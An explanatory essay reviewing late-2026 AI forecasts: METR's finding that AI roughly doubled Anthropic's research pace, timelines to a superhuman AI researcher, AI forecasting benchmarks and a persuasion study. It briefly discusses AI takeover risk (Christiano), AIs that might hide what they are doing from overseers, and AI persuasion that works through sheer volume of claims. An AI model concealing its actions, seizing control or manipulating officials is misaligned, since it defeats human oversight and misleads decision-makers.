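OpenAI set itself a more modest goal in autumn 2025, to have an automated research intern by September 2026. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. OpenAI defined the goal, ran the tests and decided that the result was good enough, so outsiders cannot check this prediction as they could check one about revenue or a public benchmark.

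In early 2025 Dario Amodei made a prediction that was easier to test, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded this as false in the relevant sense, and argued that lines of code are the wrong measure anyway. Going by Axios' January 2026 report on Anthropic, the prediction came true about four months late at Anthropic and was wrong for the rest of the world.

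### How other forecasters did

*AI 2027*'s record is easier to judge alongside other people's forecasts. AI Digest surveyed 421 people at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025 about what AI would achieve by December 2025. They were mostly junior AI professionals with short timelines. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

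| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
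| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Like *AI 2027*, the survey's forecasters overestimated both SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern. Their revenue forecasts were much further off than *AI 2027*'s, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. But even someone who started from the correct figure and assumed that revenue would triple would have predicted only $19 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

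They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "High", which it did. Many had argued that AI would not invent truly new threats, and they seem to have been right. But OpenAI's definition also covered helping people who have basic training, and they underestimated how much AI could help such people.

People who expected human-level machines before 2030 did about as well at short-term forecasting as those who expected them later. The later group did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. One reason the results were so similar is that people can agree about benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, much of whose disagreement about dates comes from how far each trusts benchmarks as a sign of progress towards general ability. Short-term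 accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose between earlier and later dates.

Other groups have tended to expect too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar underestimate. In January, its author predicted the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year, and by early March the prediction already looked clearly too low.

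Taylor, by contrast, found that predictions about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI. But she collected striking public statements, such as Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human, and people who make such statements usually expect dramatic progress. A survey that asks everyone the same questions avoids much of this bias. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among its ten forecasts from 2025. *AI 2027* did respectably by that standard, although more of its predictions were numerical, which left less room to grade them as partial hits.

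### Whether the scenario was "postponed"

In November 2025, after Kokotajlo said publicly that his timelines had become longer, Gary Marcus published *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" when it appeared. He took Kokotajlo's statement as an admission that AGI would not come in 2027 and probably not this decade, and he argued that American policy and much of the economy rested on a fantasy. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser, was also annoyed and felt misled.

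Marcus somewhat overstated the change. In December, Kokotajlo's median forecast was the end of 2030, giving about even odds of AGI by then. 2027 had been the single year he thought most likely, not his median, so he had not withdrawn a promise. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained that news articles about its changed timelines contained substantial errors.

Marcus's own short-term forecasts also did well. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single AI would solve more than four of the hard tasks on a list that he and the researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on. Taylor graded this as correct, and thought AI could perhaps do one of the tasks, which involved reading comprehension.

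In April 2026, the AI Futures Project abandoned the forecasts Marcus was celebrating and moved its dates earlier. It did so again in August and sharply in November, when it announced in a headline that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all. Within a year of Marcus's article, the project was more confident in the 2027 date in the scenario's title than the lead author had been when he wrote the scenario.

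Kokotajlo lengthened his timelines in 2025 and shortened them in 2026, but neither revision confirms the scenario or rules it out. The revisions do suggest that officials should put little weight on any single edition of such a forecast. An official who relaxed in November 2025 because the timelines had lengthened would have had to reconsider within five months.

Marcus made one claim that events can settle. He wrote that AGI would not arrive during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

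## The measured speed-up of AI research in 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its dates forward so sharply in November 2026 mainly because of one investigation. From 12 August to 29 October, researchers from METR, whose time horizons the project had been extending since 2025, studied Anthropic's internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. On 5 November, they reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

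Until then, forecasters had relied mostly on people's own impressions of the speed-up, which METR distrusted. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR also faulted Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

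### What METR measured at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on its training compute and algorithmic efficiency, counts of the code its staff had merged, and documents about research that AIs had done alone. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, but not about particularly sensitive topics. According to Zvi, who quotes the report at length, Anthropic held back relevant information in only a few cases. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) noted that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

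The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

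METR's overall judgment is that the pace is about double that of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It makes sense that this range is wider than the confidence interval, which allows for noise in the scores but not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing.

The full speed-up depends partly on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so outsiders could not have found it. Anthropic's documentation for an earlier release, Haiku 5.5, put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. Zvi points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the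 same.

METR also says its figure might be too high, because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that much of the acceleration visible in public data came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. A company that is catching up can move faster than the leaders without help from AI.

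AI progress has also sped up before without continuing to accelerate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Two straight lines fitted those three measures best, so progress had moved from one steady pace to a faster one. If 2026 brought another such step, Anthropic could stay at its doubled pace without accelerating further.

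### How much of it came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the 80% figure is very uncertain.

The public evidence for that guess is thin. In informal polls on Slack, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little thought, and a 12-fold gain in individual productivity does not mean the whole company speeds up 12 times.

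Code output also suggests a speed-up, though this evidence has its own problems. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, argued in July that coding agents must therefore have at least doubled each researcher's effective output under any standard economic model. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before and that the code had not become wordier. Others at METR disagreed with him. The assumption is doubtful because an AI can produce long-winded code with almost no effort from the person who asked for it.

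A question about trade-offs gives a much lower number than the Slack polls. For OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents does as much as the whole team without them, each person is

1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7 times as productive.

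These researchers worked at another company, but the sevenfold difference between the two answers suggests that the question's wording affects the answer at least as much as the AI does.

Increased spending is the main rival explanation. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed. METR's finding about training compute does not fully rule out the spending explanation, since a company can also spend more on experiments, staff and data.

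People are still doing the research, whatever AI's share. METR wrote that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting them.

#### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping.

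The takeoff models disagree most on whether better research taste can make up for scarce chips. Evidence on experiment compute could help settle this, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no sign that a shortage of chips, data or new ideas would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, so it was not confident in its conclusion.

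A legislator acting on the report would have to trust METR's judgment, and METR itself considers this less than ideal. Company publications would not have been a good substitute. METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. Zvi supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

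### From a doubled pace to a superhuman researcher

Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. The simplest calculation gives the same figure. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace is 0.9 faster than before, and METR attributes about 80% of the increase to AI:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

With METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 for the overall pace, the same calculation gives anything from 1.24 to 2.6.

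Speeding up all progress by a factor of 1.7 is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments. By that reasoning, the OpenAI researchers' answers suggest a smaller speed-up at their company than METR found at Anthropic.

Lifland and colleagues put the 1.7 five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The size of that lead depends on how the figure is converted, because 1.7 measures overall progress and the story's multipliers cover only better algorithms. If algorithms normally supply half of progress, as *AI 2027* assumes, they would have to improve 2.4 times as fast to lift the overall pace to 1.7 (1 + 0.7 / 0.5), or 3.8 times as fast if they supply a quarter. The story reaches a multiplier of 3 in January 2027 and 4 in March. On this rough conversion, actual progress in November 2026 was about level with the story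 in the first case and about four months ahead in the second.

Less than three months earlier, the forecasters' own model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. Kokotajlo had put even odds on a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. After METR's report, everyone who wrote the update thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. They reached this view by comparing several methods.

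| Method | What it assumes | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace continues without accelerating | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's reports of their own speed-up | The gain keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | AI's share of research tasks keeps rising as it has | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per point on the capabilities index | Each point keeps adding more than the last | July or December 2027 |
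| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better software alone can keep progress accelerating | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | A simulation is realistic if it shows the 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method is the most persuasive because it doesn't require progress to keep accelerating. Even if progress sped up only once, in 2026, and then held steady, a straight-line extrapolation reaches the SAR by the end of 2027. But that date depends on the level of research taste an SAR needs, which the forecasters chose by judgment. The six methods are also not fully independent, since several rely on data from Anthropic.

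The last date is so early because, in the median run that passes the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. The date moves later when the forecasters also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because AI's contribution had grown faster than that in most of the runs that pass the filter.

A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is steep, because the part that AI adds grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. If that continued for another year, progress would be almost ten times faster than without AI. But nobody can tell 1.2 from 1.35 with the available evidence. If the true figure for May was 1.35, the part that AI adds doubled only once in six months, and at that rate progress a year later would be less than four times faster than without AI.

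Keeping only a small fraction of a model's runs is also a problem. When events fall that far out in the tail of the model's predictions, the model may be missing something, and the runs that are kept would be missing it too. Lifland and colleagues looked for such a mistake but could not reach strong conclusions.

Zvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting, and that others changed their minds only because they had ignored what the companies had been saying for months. Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a speed-up of just 1.15x to 1.3x this year. In Zvi's view, small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can change the dates dramatically, so a sensible plan has to work whether or not a SAR arrives in 2027.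 His forecast is close to the AI Futures Project's, and a government would have to prepare in much the same way for a 40% chance as for a 60% one.

### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

Ramez Naam thinks that forecasts like these rest on the wrong data. In September, OpenAI published monthly figures on how often its AIs succeeded at real research tasks of different lengths, and updated them in November. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period. Naam calculates from these figures that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

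Estimates based on the capabilities index put the 80% time horizon at roughly six to nine hours, which is 33 times higher than in OpenAI's data and 41 times higher than in Google's. The path in *AI 2027* is more than 100 times too high. Naam attributes the discrepancy to how people build benchmarks, which need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while most real work is messier.

Part of the gap may come from differences in how well the people being timed knew the material. METR mostly timed newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long on METR's own code as people who knew it. If OpenAI's task lengths describe its own experienced staff, adjusting by the same ratio would shrink the gap from 33-fold to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam accepts that such a difference exists and could be as large as tenfold, but he says it is too small to explain the whole gap.

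In spring 2026, Redwood Research estimated that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this gap was not growing quickly. It used a 50% success rate, which may explain some of the disagreement with Naam. On software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, it found horizons about 20 times longer than METR's. The same model's horizon can therefore differ 40-fold or more between kinds of work, so a forecaster has to decide which kind AI research most resembles.

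If horizons kept doubling every four months, even a hundredfold gap would delay a SAR by only a little over two years, because closing it would take fewer than seven doublings. Naam's claim about growth therefore damages the forecasts more than his claim about the level. He finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

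OpenAI's results at lower success rates look much better for the forecasters.

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, AI succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours than it had in March on tasks half as long. Unless researchers had started choosing easier tasks, the length of task that AI could complete with a success rate in the twenties or low thirties more than doubled in seven months. Progress at an 80% success rate can be slower because some failures have little to do with task length. If 15% of requests fail because the instructions are unclear or a tool breaks, the AI must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and it may manage that only on very short tasks. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, but it depends on a good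 estimate of how common they are.

Success also varied by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

This is consistent with METR's finding that AI roughly doubled Anthropic's pace. An assistant that fails at half of its three-hour tasks can still save a great deal of time, because a researcher can check its work, discard the failures and try again. OpenAI's heaviest users evidently think AI saves them time, since the top tenth used at least $23,000 of it a day in October at list prices, about twice as much as in September.

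Naam's evidence is stronger against the next step, the SAR. A SAR has to replace the researchers who now catch the mistakes, and an AI that fails most half-day tasks is not close to doing that. The 2027 forecasts would require reliability on long, poorly defined work to improve much faster than OpenAI's data at 80% success suggest.

### Christiano's forecasts

Paul Christiano also shortened his timelines that autumn. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made modern chatbots possible, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In three public lectures in Toronto in November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and some risk within six to 12 months. He uses "takeover" to mean that AIs pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth and nobody can stop them.

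In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano thought the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He did not expect them to do that, so he hoped the chance would be much lower in practice. He was speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, and he stressed that he had no quantitative model and that any number was a subjective opinion.

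His forecast about research is more useful for dating the milestones. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he put the chance of sustained acceleration, in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next, at about two thirds. Two months earlier he had put it at 50%, although he had little confidence in the data.

BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports two pieces of evidence that the board member gave from outside the AI companies' own research. On a benchmark of jobs that take freelancers about ten hours, the share of AI work that was acceptable rose from less than 2% to about 40% in a year. He also argued that AI had brought more progress in mathematics in October than the field had seen in the previous decade. He then asked what would happen if machine learning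 progressed the same way.

He thinks it could, because the two fields are alike and companies are investing far more in automating machine learning. But he also called machine learning messier and more dependent on computing power. That is a serious difference, because testing a new training method may take weeks on thousands of chips, while a mathematician can check a proof without running anything.

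On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast the same month, Christiano gave a shorter timeline for a more advanced system. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel summarising the forecast as a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. Christiano described AIs much better than people at almost everything, so his forecast leaves hardly any time between AI that excels at research and AI that excels at politics.

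His view does not independently support the AI Futures Project's dates, because he also relies on METR's work at Anthropic. He complained that the companies hold the most important information and that METR's researchers could not publish what they had seen. If METR has misread Anthropic's data, both forecasts are probably too early.

### Judgment outside AI research

METR's headline figure covers "well-specified tasks", and METR warns that the acceleration might not extend beyond them. Whether a rival government would honour a pause is not a well-specified question. The freelance benchmark is closer to ordinary work, but even there a client says what to deliver and someone can judge the result soon afterwards.

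The speed-up is also poor evidence that AI has good research judgment. METR measured how fast models improved, not whether AI chose good experiments. An assistant with no research taste could produce much of the same speed-up by writing code quickly, finding bugs and watching training runs while people make the decisions. The filtered AI Futures Model's estimate that AI has the taste of a median researcher is inferred from the pace of progress.

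Faster research could still bring good strategic advice sooner if companies used it to learn how to train judgment from a few examples whose outcomes take a long time to appear. Nothing published by METR or OpenAI shows companies doing this. OpenAI's results suggest that progress may be uneven. Success rates differed threefold between tasks even within one company's research, where feedback comes much faster than in diplomacy.

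Leaders may have to rely on AI in a narrower way before then. Christiano expects that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for people to follow, and that companies will need AIs to measure and review other AIs. A government deciding whether to slow down would then get much of its evidence about the danger from AI systems, which might have learned to hide what they were doing.

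## How AI judgment and advice have developed so far

By late 2026, AI could forecast events a few months away about as well as the best human forecasters, and it was more persuasive than trained people in written conversations. There is much less evidence on whether it can choose a good strategy, how often leaders ask it for one, and whether its advice is honest.

### Forecasting against the best humans

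Forecasting is the easiest part of strategic judgment to score. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test containing only questions about events that have not happened yet, so no AI can have learned the answers in training. When *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced the test, with 1,000 regularly updated questions, expert forecasters beat the best language model.

The human standard is the superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score (average squared error) of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the gap would close in

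(0.101 − 0.081) / 0.016 ≈ 1.25 years.

The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The leading system, from the startup Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and has several models make forecasts. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

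"Parity" here means that the institute found no statistically significant difference between these systems and superforecasters. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as superforecasters, it would still trail them by at least this much 41% of the time by chance. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, the columnist Tim Harford gives scores on the benchmark's accuracy index of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI and 62.8 for the public.

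Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. Looking up a lot of numbers helps in answering them, and AI matched superforecasters on them in May. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. They often concern one-off events, so they are more like the questions a leader would ask. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on these questions.

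#### Objections to the parity claim

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters last took part in 2024. Since then, the institute has estimated statistically how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment has a stake in the dispute because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters, but the institute agrees that its own estimate becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

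Luck is another concern because the institute tests several systems every two weeks. One superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out that one of them would eventually reach the human score by chance. Early results have also reversed. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on the provisional rankings in March, but only one was still ahead in April, after more questions had resolved. The best AI's Brier score on market questions that spring was 0.059, about 50% worse than the superforecasters' 0.039. Cassi's lead a few months later could reflect fast progress, good luck or both.

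Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that entrants can see the current market price for each market question, so a system could score well by copying it. ForecastBench had tested 527 entrants by 11 August. At the usual 5% threshold, about 26 would appear to beat the price by luck (527 × 0.05), and after correcting for this, none did. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. On these questions, parity may therefore mean only that both do about as well as a price that other people set.

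#### Bots against professionals on the same questions

Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid some of these problems because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

The platform scores forecasters on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, a bot team's score against a team of professionals is

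100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The table combines earlier results from *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) with results from Metaculus' spring tournament.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
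| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The spring comparison used 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The professionals did better on 64% of them, but when the bots won, it was often by a larger margin. The bots were ahead on questions with numerical answers and behind on the rest, though there were too few questions of each type to be sure. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot. The bot team, which averaged several bots' forecasts, came closer to the professionals than the best single bot did.

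On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. The questions resolved within about four months and covered topics such as the price of oil and restrictions on new data centers. Entrants earned the most points by staying closest to the right answer for longest. The article gives the places but not the points, so the winner's margin is unclear.

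The entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. But he also thinks AI is now close to skilled human forecasters, which he did not think a year earlier. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, so even a small government could afford something similar.

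These results are not as far ahead of Metaculus' projection as they seem. The projection was for ordinary models with a standard prompt, and *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that good search tools and instructions improve forecasts about as much as nine months of model progress. Subtracting nine months from the projected date of mid-2027 gives autumn 2026 for the best custom systems.

### From forecasting to strategy

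Choosing between policies takes more than ordinary forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes several kinds of questions that AI has not yet been shown to answer well.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs about a year earlier on conditional forecasts, such as whether China would accept a pause in AI research if America proposed one. The AIs did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the idea of a conditional forecast. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

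Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose America would propose a pause only if China's AI companies were already struggling. China would then probably accept, but it might have slowed down anyway. The president needs to know what difference the proposal itself would make.

An AI could try to work this out by making a separate forecast for every combination of relevant circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. At least one company does something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. The institute is testing this in Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Governments can't replay a treaty negotiation that way. Success would show that an AI can separate cause from coincidence in a simple world, but diplomacy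 is much less predictable than the game.

Long-range questions are even harder to test. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* tested a system from FutureSearch, whose forecasters had contributed to *AI 2027*'s estimate of when a superhuman coder would arrive. Asked whether respiratory infections in America would fall by half by 2040, the system gave a 7% chance after five minutes. Its reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that people might not bother with a daily nasal spray. The reasoning is sensible, but nobody can score the forecast for years. A forecaster at Mantic, another AI forecasting startup, told Hindustan Times that he thought people were still better at forecasting years ahead, though competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a rigorous test.

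Researchers can test an AI on past events to avoid waiting for outcomes, but telling it to ignore what it knows about those events does not work. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend they did not know what had happened.

AI forecasters also seem to be weak on AI progress, the subject of the vote in *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten reports that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. The blog counts this forecast among their failures. Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, which may work badly in a field that changes so fast. Some experts think these misses are all one mistake, since different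 AI skills tend to improve together. Either way, a government deciding whether to slow AI research would have reason to doubt an AI's forecast of the pace of that research.

### Persuasion

An adviser can also win an argument without being right. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other universities compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*).

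In the first three experiments, participants rated how much they agreed with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with an AI or a person, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much further the persuaders moved opinion than that chat did.

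| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. This narrowed its lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, measured against the AI in the same experiment. (The table's 4.6 uses the AI's average across experiments.)

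The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

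A fourth experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the human persuaders' effect nor the effect on donations was still detectable. This is somewhat reassuring about a single conversation, but an official might consult an adviser every day, and nobody in the study had a long relationship with the AI. The participants were also paid online volunteers, who had less reason to argue back than a minister defending a department.

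### What the results do to the sceptics' predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not clearly beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has caught up with top human forecasters very quickly, but its tournament results do not show it clearly ahead, so it goes too far to call the forecasting prediction falsified. In Metaculus' spring tournament, even at the top of the 95% interval, the bots would have assigned actual outcomes only about 2% more probability than the professionals did. The win in the September cup was against a mixed field.

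Future AI scores will be a better test. If people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, AI should level off around their score. Otherwise, it should keep improving well past them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, we should see which happens within a year or two. But the comparison may become harder to interpret because the human forecasters use AI too. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed their human teams "simple automated tools", which probably don't include language models.

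The persuasion study hardly tests their other prediction. Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs very little, and they had already dismissed similar experiments with £20. They had also made an exception for cases where AI wins because human persuaders run out of patience. The AI's advantage in this study comes close to that exception, since it disappears when the AI has to write at human speed. But a government whose officials talked to the AI at full speed would still be exposed to that advantage.

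### Who is asking AI for strategic advice

Little use by leaders has been documented. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic has worked for the British government and gives a large American company scenarios of how regulation in its industry might develop. The article does not describe the government work or say whether any minister acted on it. Preseen's co-founder says hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy forecasts because they can make money from them right away. They also find out quickly when a forecast is wrong.

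These companies mainly sell probabilities and scenarios, so their clients still have to decide what to do. Nobody appears to have published a study comparing the decisions leaders made with AI advice to those they made without it. Contracts also don't show informal use, since an official can ask an ordinary chatbot about a rival's intentions without leaving a public record.

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to getting a forecast. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Telling the Future argues that working out how to use forecasts in decisions may be the harder problem. A president who learns that a treaty has a 40% chance of surviving five years still has to decide whether that is good enough.

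Harford adds that a forecast's value comes partly from making it. When officials plan for different scenarios together, they have to think about events they did not expect, and they miss this if a machine just gives them a number. He also cites research by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments reduces political polarization.

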